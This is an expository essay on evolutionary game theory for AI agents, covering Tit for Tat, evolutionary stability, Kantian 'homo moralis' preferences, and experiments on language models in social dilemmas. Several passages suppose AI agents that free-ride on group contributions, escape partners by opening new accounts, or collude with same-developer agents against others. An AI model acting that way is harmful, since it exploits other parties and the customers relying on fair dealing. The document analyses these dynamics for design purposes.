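When two agents expect to meet again, each can base its next move on the other's last one, so an agent that defects now may lose more later than it gains. The best-known strategy built on this idea is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, recounts that 14 strategies and one that moved at random played each other in games of 200 moves. Tit for Tat had the highest average score and won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner in a game, but it won both tournaments because it did well with partners willing to cooperate and lost little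 to the rest.

Axelrod then used the second tournament's scores for an ecological simulation, in which each strategy's share of the next round depended on its score in the previous one. Strategies that exploited naive cooperators did well until those cooperators disappeared, and Tit for Tat eventually outgrew all its rivals. But no new strategies entered after the start, so the simulation showed only that Tit for Tat could beat that particular field.

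### When Tit for Tat keeps defectors out

Suppose that after each round, the same two agents play another round with probability w. An agent that earns R in every round then has an expected total payoff of R + wR + w²R + …, or R/(1 − w). Each agent earns this in a population where everyone plays Tit for Tat.

Tit for Tat remembers only one move, so a mutant's best plan depends only on whether its partner is about to cooperate or defect. That leaves two plans to check, apart from simply cooperating. A mutant that always defects gets T once and P from then on, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). A mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets T and S in turn, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Neither earns more than the residents if

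w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) and w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the standard payoffs, these limits are 1/2 and 2/3. The chance of another round must meet both, so Tit for Tat resists invasion if that chance is at least 2/3, which means games last three rounds or more on average.

The table shows total payoffs at w = 0.9, when a game lasts ten rounds on average.

| | Against Tit for Tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
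|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A lone Tit for Tat agent among defectors earns 9 while each defector earns 10, so it cannot spread. But if Tit for Tat agents make up more than 1/17 of the population, about 6 per cent, they meet each other often enough to earn more than the defectors. A developer whose thousand agents all defect could therefore restore cooperation by converting 59 of them to Tit for Tat. In the one-shot game, the developer would have to convert all of them.

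All this assumes that a defector cannot escape its partner. Brembs describes a model by Enquist and Leimar with "Free Riders", which always defect and leave any partner that stops cooperating. If Free Riders find new partners fast enough, cooperation is not stable, however long partnerships can last. An AI agent that can open a new account after each deal is in much the same position as a Free Rider.

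### Unconditional cooperators drift in

Tit for Tat meets the first ESS condition but fails the second. Tit for Tat players and unconditional cooperators both earn 30 in any mixture of the two, so selection does not remove the unconditional cooperators. Tit for Tat is therefore only neutrally stable, and the share of unconditional cooperators can rise or fall by chance.

As the share c of unconditional cooperators grows, defection becomes more profitable. A rare unconditional defector earns 14 + 36c, which exceeds the residents' 30 once c passes 44 per cent. A more careful mutant could defect once, cooperate in the next round to see how its partner reacts, and then defect for good only if the partner did not retaliate. It would earn 29.3 against Tit for Tat and 48.2 against an unconditional cooperator, so it could invade once c passes about 4 per cent.

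Cooperation does not always collapse at that point. Defectors first exploit the unconditional cooperators until few are left. If enough Tit for Tat agents remain, they then recover and drive the defectors out, but if drift has left too few Tit for Tat agents, defection takes over.

### No fixed rule is evolutionarily stable

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every rule without a random element shares Tit for Tat's weakness, so none can be an ESS in this game. This doesn't contradict the calculation above, because Axelrod's notion of stability required only that no single mutant do better against the population. If a mutant does equally well against the population, an ESS must also do better against that mutant than the mutant does against itself.

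Brembs illustrates their argument with two mutants. "Tit for Two Tats" retaliates only after two defections in a row. "Suspicious Tit for Tat" defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Tit for Two Tats earns the same as Tit for Tat as long as everyone cooperates. Against the suspicious mutant, however, Tit for Tat ends up in endless mutual retaliation and earns 23.7 at w = 0.9, while Tit for Two Tats ignores the first defection and earns 27. If recurrent mutation keeps a few suspicious agents in the population, Tit for Two Tats spreads through selection, without needing drift. But an agent can exploit Tit for Two Tats by defecting every other round, which earns 40.5 and never triggers retaliation.

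The tolerant rule does better than Tit for Tat against the suspicious mutant whenever w is greater than (T − R)/(R − S). Tit for Tat needs w to meet the same limit to keep out alternating mutants, so a Tit for Tat population that can keep them out is open to invasion by the tolerant rule when the suspicious mutant is also present.

According to Brembs, the general proof holds when w exceeds the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). With the standard payoffs this threshold is 1/3, which is very low for agents in a lasting relationship. The proof also applies to populations of unconditional defectors. In such a population, a suspicious Tit for Tat agent defects in every round and earns the same as the others. If it meets a rare Tit for Two Tats agent, it earns 32, while a defector would earn 17.6. Universal defection is therefore not an ESS in the repeated game, although it is one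 in the one-shot game.

Such an invasion can be very slow. If suspicious agents make up 1 per cent of the population, Tit for Two Tats earns only about 0.1 per cent more than Tit for Tat and would need more than 6,000 generations to grow from one agent in a thousand to half of the population. A developer who occasionally restores the original code could ignore this kind of threat, but not the careful defector that needs only a few unconditional cooperators.

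### Errors, randomness and cycles

One reply to Boyd and Lorberbaum is that real agents make mistakes. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a pure strategy can be an ESS if there is always some chance of error and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Errors break the ties because they create situations that would otherwise never occur, including those that call for retaliation.

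Tit for Tat doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent can earn more by forgiving a mistaken defection than by following the rule and retaliating. Suppose one of two Tit for Tat agents defects by mistake at w = 0.9. If its partner retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the partner earns 26.3 from then on. If the partner forgives the mistake, it earns 30.

A small change to the rule fixes this. An agent that defects by mistake accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn, and then both agents cooperate again. If no further errors occur, the partner now earns 32 by retaliating and 30 by forgiving. The offender earns 27 if it accepts the punishment immediately and 25.3 if it defects once more and accepts it a round later. Both agents therefore have a reason to carry out their part of the punishment, provided they can tell whether the first defection was a mistake or deliberate.

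Brembs reports that Lorberbaum extended the instability proof in 1994 to mixed strategies, which choose between actions at random. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that sequences of mutants can destabilise every Nash equilibrium of the game. If the set of possible strategies is unlimited, populations move between equilibria with different levels of cooperation.

The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund simulated such movements in the early 1990s. One simulation, described by Brembs, started with 99 random strategies and one close to Tit for Tat, all with some chance of error. Near-unconditional defectors grew first. When they had few strategies left to exploit, the Tit for Tat agents took over, and then gave way to "Generous Tit for Tat", which forgives a third of all defections. Tit for Tat was needed to remove the defectors, but it was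 too harsh to last once they were gone.

Nowak and Sigmund then let strategies depend on an agent's own last move as well, and kept adding random mutants. In the run that Brembs shows, Generous Tit for Tat prevailed for a time, then even more forgiving strategies drifted in and defectors invaded. Tit for Tat later displaced the defectors and was followed by Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) describes Pavlov's success as unexpected. According to Brembs, strategies close to Pavlov won in more than 80 per cent of the 40 runs.

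Pavlov lasts because it doesn't let unconditional cooperators drift in. When it defects against one by mistake, it scores 5, so it continues to defect. But a developer may not want agents that exploit every partner that doesn't retaliate. Pavlov is also barely safe from defectors. An unconditional defector alternates between scoring 5 and 1 against it, an average of 3 per round, which is as much as each of two Pavlov agents earns when they play each other. The successful versions were slightly less willing to return to cooperation after mutual defection, which was enough to make them stable against defectors.

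### Retaliation has to be used

When everyone cooperates, agents that are ready to retaliate earn the same as agents that are not, so selection does not maintain the readiness to retaliate. As Tit for Tat gets better at sustaining cooperation, selection therefore does less to preserve its retaliation.

A developer could keep retaliation in use by adding agents that always defect. If they make up 1 per cent of an agent's partners and w = 0.9, Tit for Tat earns 0.09 more per game than unconditional cooperation, an advantage of 0.3 per cent. The ratio of unconditional cooperators to Tit for Tat agents would then halve about every 230 generations. If the ability to retaliate lowers an agent's payoff by more than 0.09 per game, for example because the agent has to keep records of its partners, selection removes that ability anyway.

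Which rule spreads also depends on the test agents. Unconditional defectors give Tit for Tat an advantage over Tit for Two Tats, because the more tolerant rule loses an extra round to them. Suspicious Tit for Tat agents give Tit for Two Tats the advantage, because it avoids the endless retaliation that Tit for Tat gets into with them. A developer who planted only suspicious agents would gradually breed a population that tolerates occasional cheating.

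### How language models play

Language models are not Tit for Tat programs, even when they cooperate often. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play games against copies of themselves, telling them in advance that each game would last ten rounds. They framed the game as a criminal interrogation, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 in place of the usual payoffs. They multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 10,000 games in five languages.

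All five models changed their behaviour when every payoff was multiplied by the same number, even though in standard game theory this does not affect which choice is best.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

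Grok mostly defected at the smallest penalties and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Most of the change occurred at small penalties, and Han and colleagues leave open whether the stakes, how the models process decimals, or something else in the prompt caused it.

Each agent also received a one-line instruction that it was cooperative or selfish. At every payoff scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish. For Qwen, the difference was 91 percentage points at the two smallest scales and 68 points at the others. At least in this game, a developer who relied on the cooperative instruction to make Qwen cooperate would have got less cooperation than with the selfish one.

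The models also reciprocated less than Tit for Tat would. In all five, an agent's next move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. Qwen was slightly more likely to cooperate after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. Most games didn't exactly match any of the four textbook rules the researchers compared them with, and nearly all the play they labelled Tit for Tat fit that rule only approximately. A high cooperation rate between copies of a model therefore doesn't show that the model would retaliate against a cheat.

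*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found similarly fixed habits in a collective-risk dilemma, a game designed to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units. For players who care only about average earnings, reaching the target is worthwhile for the group if p is above one half.

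The models were the same as in the payoff-scaling study, except that GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.4 Nano. All except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target half the time at 90 per cent risk and never at 10 per cent. All five models except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even at zero risk, when a contribution could benefit nobody. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at 10 per cent risk. Strong risk aversion could explain the contributions at low risk, but not those at zero risk under the original prompt.

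The models responded to their partners, though not in the most profitable way. When five programs that never contributed put the target out of reach, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing once this was clear from the history, but Qwen and Grok continued. Qwen also tended to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the pool was one round of fair shares short of the target, Qwen contributed nothing in 92 per cent of cases. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups never missed it.

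### What selection does with these strategies

A fixed model's behaviour shows what a population starts with, but finding out what lasts requires specifying who copies whom. Han and colleagues simulated copying among agents that followed four textbook rules: always cooperate, always defect, Tit for Tat and Pavlov. In a population of 100, each agent compared its earnings with another agent's and was more likely to copy the other's rule the more the other earned. Multiplying the payoffs strengthens selection because it widens the differences in earnings. The rules coexisted mostly by chance at the smallest payoffs, while unconditional defection took over almost completely at the largest.

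Defection was more common at the largest payoffs than at the smallest in all 80 versions of the simulation. The models' pooled play showed the opposite trend, mainly because of GPT and Grok. At a quarter of the original penalties and above, 26 to 31 per cent of the models' games resembled unconditional defection, compared with 45 to 100 per cent of the simulated population.

This doesn't refute the prediction, because the language models never underwent selection and their weights stayed the same however much they earned. If firms began to copy agents according to their earnings, selection would start from the models' current cooperation, and higher stakes could make that cooperation disappear faster. But the simulation describes selection among textbook rules that the models seldom followed exactly, so its results don't show where a population of these models would end up.

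Zúñiga Bolívar comes closer by letting selection act on strategies that language models wrote. He asked each of four models (one Claude, two Gemini and one GPT) for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles. The models turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Each of the twelve agents in a population had one of the three attitudes and played a random strategy of that type in every match. Selection followed a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied and each copy replaced another agent, until only one attitude was left.

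The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive agents, for strategies written under the plainest prompt. With "noise", each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

| Author of the strategies | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
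| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| *Chance alone* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without noise, selection strongly favoured the other two attitudes over aggression, because their strategies retaliated. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive agents earned about 1.1 points per round against cooperative agents, while cooperative agents earned 3.0 with each other. Noise removed much of this advantage. Other prompts gave worse results, and up to 77 per cent of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash's strategies ended in aggression when there was noise and an aggressive majority.

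The same results show drift. Claude's cooperative and neutral strategies almost always cooperated with each other and earned about the same, and each of these two attitudes took over in 49 per cent of the runs that began with equal numbers. The process then stopped because it had no mutation, so it could not show whether the winners would later lose the retaliation that had protected them.

In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four Chinese models and had a single other model, GPT-5.4 Mini, turn all their strategies into code, so that differences in the four models' coding ability would not affect the results. From equal starting numbers, aggressive agents took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated and earned 43 per cent of what its cooperative ones did, while DeepSeek's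 cooperated some of the time and earned 73 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies fit the same pattern, cooperating fairly often and earning 81 per cent. The more successful aggressive strategies defected selectively, as the careful mutant among the Tit for Tat agents does.

In both papers, each population contained strategies from a single model, so neither shows which model would win in a mixed market. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a study by Willis and colleagues that used hundreds of agents and cultural imitation, in which newer models made the outcome worse. He leaves open whether the larger population or the different way of copying explains this.

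Huynh and colleagues simulated selection among models, using the payoffs from their mixed groups. Agents tended to copy those that earned more, and occasionally one switched to a new model. In a population of six, all playing in one group, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups weighted by the outcome of selection reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the model was picked at random.

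Suppose five Gemini agents contribute 20 units each and one Qwen agent contributes 18. The pool ends at 118, just short of the target. With a 90 per cent risk of losing everything, the Qwen agent keeps 2.2 units on average and each Gemini agent keeps 2.0. All six would have kept 20 if the Qwen agent had contributed 20 too. But the others copy the Qwen agent because it still does better than they do.

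In a population of 30 spread over many tables, Qwen agents are also compared with Gemini agents that never meet Qwen and keep their 20 units. Selection then favoured Gemini at risks of 50 and 90 per cent, and this switch to Gemini appeared in populations as small as seven or eight agents. At a risk of 10 per cent, selection favoured Qwen at both population sizes. The results also depended on fairly strong selection and on which other models were available. For a developer, the group within which agents are compared can therefore matter as much as the code they follow, because ranking agents only against their own teammates rewards the one that contributes least.

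## Agents that ask what would happen if everyone did the same

Tit for Tat needs partners that meet repeatedly. Two AI agents that close a single deal in a large market may never meet again, and neither can tell what the other values. A developer could still get such agents to cooperate by giving them preferences that make cooperation worthwhile without the threat of retaliation. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) worked out which of these preferences would survive selection.

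The tests in this section use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. Selection acts on agents' preferences, whereas in the tests described so far it acts on fixed strategies. An agent's preferences determine what it does, and the points it earns determine how fast agents with those preferences spread. An agent that cares about honesty may be content with a deal even if cheating would have earned it more, but only its earnings affect how often it gets copied. The approach suits AI agents because developers mostly give them goals and rules and leave individual decisions to the agents.

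### A weight on doing the right thing

Write π(x, y) for the points that an agent earns if it does x and its partner does y. Alger and Weibull call an agent *homo moralis* if it maximises

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x).

The first part, ordinary self-interest, is what the agent earns given what its partner does. The second part is what the agent would earn if its partner did the same as it does, even though the agent knows its partner may do something else. Alger and Weibull compare this second part to Kant's categorical imperative, the rule to act only on principles that one could want everyone to follow. The agent's degree of morality, κ, ranges from 0 to 1. An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it, regardless of what its partner does.

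Which κ lasts depends on how agents are matched. The index of assortativity, σ, measures how much more likely agents are to meet their own type than under random matching. When mutants are very rare, σ is the probability that a mutant's partner is also a mutant. With random matching in a large population, σ is 0. Between siblings it is one half, because a child with a rare inherited trait usually got it from one parent, and a sibling has a one-half chance of inheriting it from that parent too.

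The theorem is that agents with κ = σ are evolutionarily stable. A rare mutant that does y among residents that do x earns, on average,

(1 − σ) π(y, x) + σ π(y, y),

because it meets residents most of the time and its own kind with probability σ. This is exactly what an agent with κ = σ maximises. The residents already do what would pay a mutant best, so a mutant can at most equal them.

Alger and Weibull attach conditions to both halves of the theorem. Agents with κ = σ are stable against every type that would behave differently if they have a single best reply to each strategy they could settle on among themselves. Any other type is unstable if it settles on a single strategy that agents with κ = σ would never settle on, and if the range of possible mutants is wide enough to include, for every strategy, a type that always prefers it. Both halves assume that agents know how common each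 type is, but not which type they are facing, and that they do what is best by their own preferences.

The stable weight κ depends only on how agents are matched, not on the game they play. If a platform pays agents for good conduct or fines them for bad conduct, they will behave differently, but selection will still favour the same κ.

### Too much morality

Suppose two agents work on a shared project. Each unit of effort earns each of them 1 point, and an agent loses x²/2 points by making an effort of x. If its partner makes an effort of y, the agent earns π(x, y) = x + y − x²/2. Homo moralis maximises (1 + κ)x + (1 − κ)y − x²/2 by choosing x = 1 + κ, whatever its partner does. The last column of the table shows the earnings of a rare mutant with an effort of 1.5 when σ = 0.5.

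| Residents' κ | Residents' effort | Each resident earns | The mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.125 |

The fully moral population is the most productive, but it doesn't last. The mutant earns 2.375 when it meets a resident, which makes an effort of 2, and 1.875 when it meets its own kind. Each happens half of the time, so the mutant averages 2.125, more than the residents' 2. If agents are copied in proportion to their points, the mutants grow from one in a thousand to half of the population in about 110 rounds. Once they have replaced everyone, each agent earns 1.875. So if a designer makes agents more moral than the way they meet can sustain, the population will lose the excess.

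A completely selfish mutant, with an effort of 1, would earn 2 among the fully moral residents, the same as they do. Only mutants with an effort between 1 and 2 do better than the residents. A developer who tests a moral population only against completely selfish agents would miss the ones that can invade.

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if agents can cooperate with some probability. With the payoffs used here, homo moralis always defects if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3. In between, it cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 2/3 at κ = 0.5. Full cooperation in a one-shot game therefore lasts only if σ is at least 2/3. At σ = 0.6, unconditional cooperators earn 3 each and keep out unconditional defectors, which would earn 2.6. But a mutant that defects one time in ten earns about 3.01 and slowly takes over.

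Partly moral agents can still do much better than selfish ones. In the earlier contest over a resource, selfish agents fight half the time and earn 0.5 each on average. Agents with κ = 0.5 fight one time in six and earn 0.94, close to the 1 they would earn if nobody ever fought.

### How this differs from altruism

An altruist values its own earnings plus its partner's, multiplied by some weight. In the shared project, an altruist with a weight of 0.5 makes the same effort as homo moralis with κ = 0.5. In other games the two behave differently, as in an example that Alger and Weibull credit to Ariel Rubinstein.

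Suppose two agents have to take different roles to get a job done. The agent in the first role earns 2 points and the other earns 1, but if both choose the same role, neither earns anything. Now suppose everyone in a population chooses the first role, so nobody earns anything. An altruist that joins takes the second role, and its partner earns 2 points. A selfish newcomer does the same, because 1 point is better than none. A fully moral newcomer follows the rule that would be best if everybody followed it, which is to pick a role at random. Its partner then earns only 1 point on average, so the moral agent is less helpful here than the selfish one.

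Assigning the roles by public lottery removes the problem. Fully moral agents then take the role they get, and their average earnings rise from 0.75 to 1.5. A developer who gives agents a "what if everyone did this" rule should therefore also give them a way to tell their roles apart.

### Larger groups

Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, extend the theorem to groups of any size. In a group of n, homo moralis considers what it would earn if none, some or all of the others did as it does, and weights each case. It is stable only if these weights match the probabilities that none, some or all of a rare mutant's partners are also mutants. If the partners' types are independent of each other, a single number, σ, is again enough, and the agent acts as if each of the others would copy it with probability σ.

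The extension was partly meant to test whether morality can last only in small groups. In the shared project, if every member gets the full benefit of everyone's effort, the stable effort is 1 + (n − 1)σ. For ten agents at σ = 0.5, the stable effort is 5.5, and each agent earns about 39.9 points. Selfish agents would earn 9.5 each, and the most all ten could each earn is 50. Larger groups do not weaken morality in this case, because each unit of effort benefits more agents.

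If the members instead divide the proceeds equally, the stable effort falls from 0.75 in a group of two to 0.55 in a group of ten. In a contest for a single prize, moral agents try less hard than selfish ones, because if everyone tried harder, they would all lose points and there would still be only one prize.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem gives no protection against types that behave like the residents. An agent with the fixed rule "always make an effort of 1.5" earns as much in the shared project as homo moralis with κ = 0.5, so it can spread by random drift. If the cost of effort later doubles, the moral agents reduce their effort to 0.75, while the others keep to 1.5. By then, drift may have replaced most of the agents that could adapt. Selfish agents can persist for the same reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with σ below 1/4, for example, both selfish agents and agents with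 κ = σ defect.

A stable value doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the same agents may settle on more than one strategy. In the earlier coordination game, if everyone uses protocol B, an agent with κ = 0.5 assigns a value of 2 to staying on B and 1.5 to switching to A, which is half of the 3 points that two A agents earn. So a population with a stable moral code can remain on the worse protocol.

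The game must also be symmetric, or at least give every agent an equal chance of each role. In this model, a rich agent with enough morality gives something to a poor one because it might have been the poor one. An agent that only sells has no such reason, so the theorem doesn't cover markets in which agents keep the same role permanently.

In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) give a counterexample to the central result even within these limits, and a way to repair the result. They also show that it fails if agents can settle on mixed equilibria, in which they choose at random, or coordinate on different roles. With mixed equilibria, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Designers therefore have less reason to rely on the exact formula. The calculation for the shared project doesn't depend on it, because there each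 type has one best effort whatever its partner does.

Small populations deviate from the theorem in the other direction. A single mutant among twelve agents can never meet its own type, while the residents mostly meet theirs. This lowers the stable effort in the shared project to 10/11, slightly below a selfish agent's. An agent gains on its rivals by reducing its effort when they lose more from the reduction than it does. Qwen succeeded in a similar way in Huynh and colleagues' groups of six.

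### What σ could be for AI agents

Alger and Weibull write about people, so applying σ to AI agents is an extrapolation. The most useful starting point is their model of a population divided into many groups of n members. A new value appears in one group, where μ members adopt it on average, and agents find their partners within their own group with probability p. Then

σ = p (μ − 1)/(n − 1).

In their example, new teaching on business ethics influences 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all partnerships form between classmates. This makes σ about 0.2.

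Suppose each group is a fleet of 1,000 copies of one model, run by one firm, and half of an agent's interactions are with other agents in its fleet. If an update changes the whole fleet at once, σ is 0.5. If the update reaches only 100 agents, σ is about 0.05, and if a single agent rewrites its own instructions, σ is 0. For σ to be high, copies of a model must therefore change together as well as meet often.

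Staged releases, in which a firm first tries an update on a few agents, can therefore mislead the firm. Suppose all fleets are selfish and earn 1.5 per agent in the shared project, and one firm tests a version with κ = 0.5. Its agents would earn 1.625 each if the whole fleet switched, but if only 100 switched, those agents would earn about 1.40, because most of their partners would still make the selfish effort. A cautious firm would conclude that the moral version performs worse and drop it, although a full release would have raised earnings.

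The reverse can happen too. In a world of fleets with κ = 0.5, one agent that turns selfish earns 2 while the others earn 1.875. If the firm copies its own best earners, selfishness spreads through the fleet until every agent earns only 1.75. Agents in the other fleets earn more than this, so competition between fleets favours the moral agents. No single κ is stable against both lone deviants and fleet-wide updates, because the two come with different values of σ.

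Platforms can raise σ by sorting agents. If a platform matches agents with similar records, for instance, honest agents will mostly deal with each other, and so will cheats, even if the agents know nothing about their partners. Sorting by a visible label, such as the developer's name, has a different effect. Alger and Weibull predict that people who can recognise each other's group will show some morality towards members of their own group and none towards others. If the same held for AI agents, one developer's agents would treat each other well and exploit everyone else's, which customers and regulators might well call collusion.

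In a large open market with random partners, σ is close to 0 and selfishness is stable. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be moral in the family and quite selfish in an anonymous market. A developer who wants one moral code to last in both settings would need something else, such as enforcement, to sustain it in the market.

These results assume that the matching stays fixed. Alger and Weibull leave out partner choice because it would bring in signals and mimicry. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, lets the tendency to meet one's own kind evolve along with the preferences, and the theorem then fails. In his model, behaviour is unstable if it isn't a Nash equilibrium or if someone could be made better off at nobody's expense. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this appears to rule out both universal cooperation and universal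 defection. For AI agents, σ is therefore a safer design tool when the platform controls the matching than when the agents do.

It is also unclear how a developer would give a language model a particular κ. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number does not change how homo moralis behaves, but it changed the behaviour of all five models that Han and colleagues tested. A written instruction to consider what would happen if everyone did the same may therefore produce different degrees of morality in different situations.

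### Which moral foundations last

Homo moralis has only one moral dimension, but people seem to have several. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed to describe human moral judgement, traces moral systems to five concerns. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) turn each concern into a bonus that an agent feels for certain outcomes of a two-player game with two actions, while selection still depends only on the points.

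In this model, unlike Alger and Weibull's, partners meet at random and can see each other's principles before they act. The model also uses a weaker test, close to neutral stability. In the table, the "right" action is the one that would be best if both agents took it.

| Foundation | The agent feels a bonus for | Prisoner's Dilemma | Contest over a resource | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
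| Care | leaving its partner as well off as possible | stable | not stable | stable |
| Fairness | making earnings as equal as possible | stable | stable | stable |
| Loyalty | helping a partner that takes the right action and harming one that doesn't | stable | stable | stable |
| Authority | getting as far ahead of its partner as possible | not stable | not stable | stable |
| Sanctity | taking the right action whatever its partner does | stable | not stable | stable |

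Sanctity is the closest counterpart to homo moralis, and it fails in the contest. Fairness and Loyalty are stable in every type of game where any preference is stable. Avataneo and colleagues conclude that the smallest moral code that brings every available improvement needs only one of these two. Their designer of moral codes educates children, but a developer who gives AI agents a code and then has to leave them to compete faces a similar task.

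Stability requires the right size of bonus as well as the right principle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents of the stable type must cooperate with each other. Defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points more than cooperating, so the bonus for mutual cooperation must be at least 2. The agents must also defect against a partner that cooperates only most of the time, so the bonus can be no more than 2. If Fairness gives a bonus of 2.5 for mutual cooperation and none for mutual defection, the agents still cooperate with a mutant that cooperates 70 per cent of the time. That mutant earns 3.6 points from them, more than the 3 they earn from each other.

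Avataneo and colleagues use the term "moral overdrive" for principles that can outweigh material payoffs by any amount and still be stable. They prove that no principle can do this in a game where it also improves on what selfish agents would achieve. This is demanding for developers, because a bonus of exactly 2 leaves an agent indifferent between cooperating with its own kind and cheating it, and no training method is likely to set a bonus that precisely or keep it there.

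The result also depends on how well agents can see each other's principles. If they can usually but not always see them, no preference is stable any longer in the contest over a resource. The same is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma if one agent may see its partner's principles without revealing its own. When principles are hidden and assortativity is strong, the weight κ need not be exact. At σ = 0.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every κ from 2/3 to 1 leads to full cooperation, and no mutant that behaves differently can invade.

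## Agents that can read each other's values

In a large open market, where agents meet at random and cannot tell what their partners value, selfishness is stable. A hidden value changes only what its owner does, and in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma cooperating always earns the owner fewer points than defecting would. If partners can see the value, it also changes what they do. When they recognise an agent as trustworthy, they may offer it deals that they refuse to everyone else, and it can gain more from these deals than it gives up by not cheating.

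The economist Robert Frank made this argument about the human conscience in 1987. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* describes his model, in which a conscience is a commitment device that restricts a person's own choices in a way others can rely on. People show imperfect signs of having a conscience, and others use these signs to judge whom to trust.

In Güth and Yaari's model, and in much of the work that followed it, agents can see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, explain that unselfish preferences typically survive there because they lead other agents to act in ways that benefit the agent that holds them. Suppose an agent earns 3 points from mutual cooperation but values it at 6. It then prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Two such agents that see each other's preferences can cooperate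 and earn 3 each. If such an agent instead sees that its partner is selfish, it defects, and both earn 1. The selfish agent would have earned 5 if it could have hidden its preferences. But an agent that values mutual cooperation this highly, like one with too large a Fairness bonus, can still be exploited by a partner that visibly defects some of the time.

### The secret handshake

An agent can avoid this exploitation by cooperating only with its own kind. In 1990, the economist Arthur Robson showed how such agents could invade a population of defectors with a "secret handshake". The mutants send a signal that the residents don't notice or can't use. They cooperate with anyone who gives the same signal and defect against everyone else. A mimic also gives the signal but always defects. The table shows what each type earns.

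| | Against a defector | Against a handshaker | Against a mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defector** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Handshaker** | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Mimic** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If handshakers make up a share m of a population of defectors, they earn 1 + 2m on average and the defectors earn 1. Handshakers therefore do better than defectors at any share, whereas Tit for Tat agents must make up about 6 per cent of the population before they do. The advantage is tiny at first because handshakers rarely meet each other. Ten handshakers among a thousand agents need about 55 rounds to grow to half of the population.

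Mimics spread much faster. Ten mimics among a thousand handshakers grow to more than half of the population in the ninth round, exactly as defectors do among unconditional cooperators. Everyone then gives the signal and defects, until mutants with a new signal start the process again.

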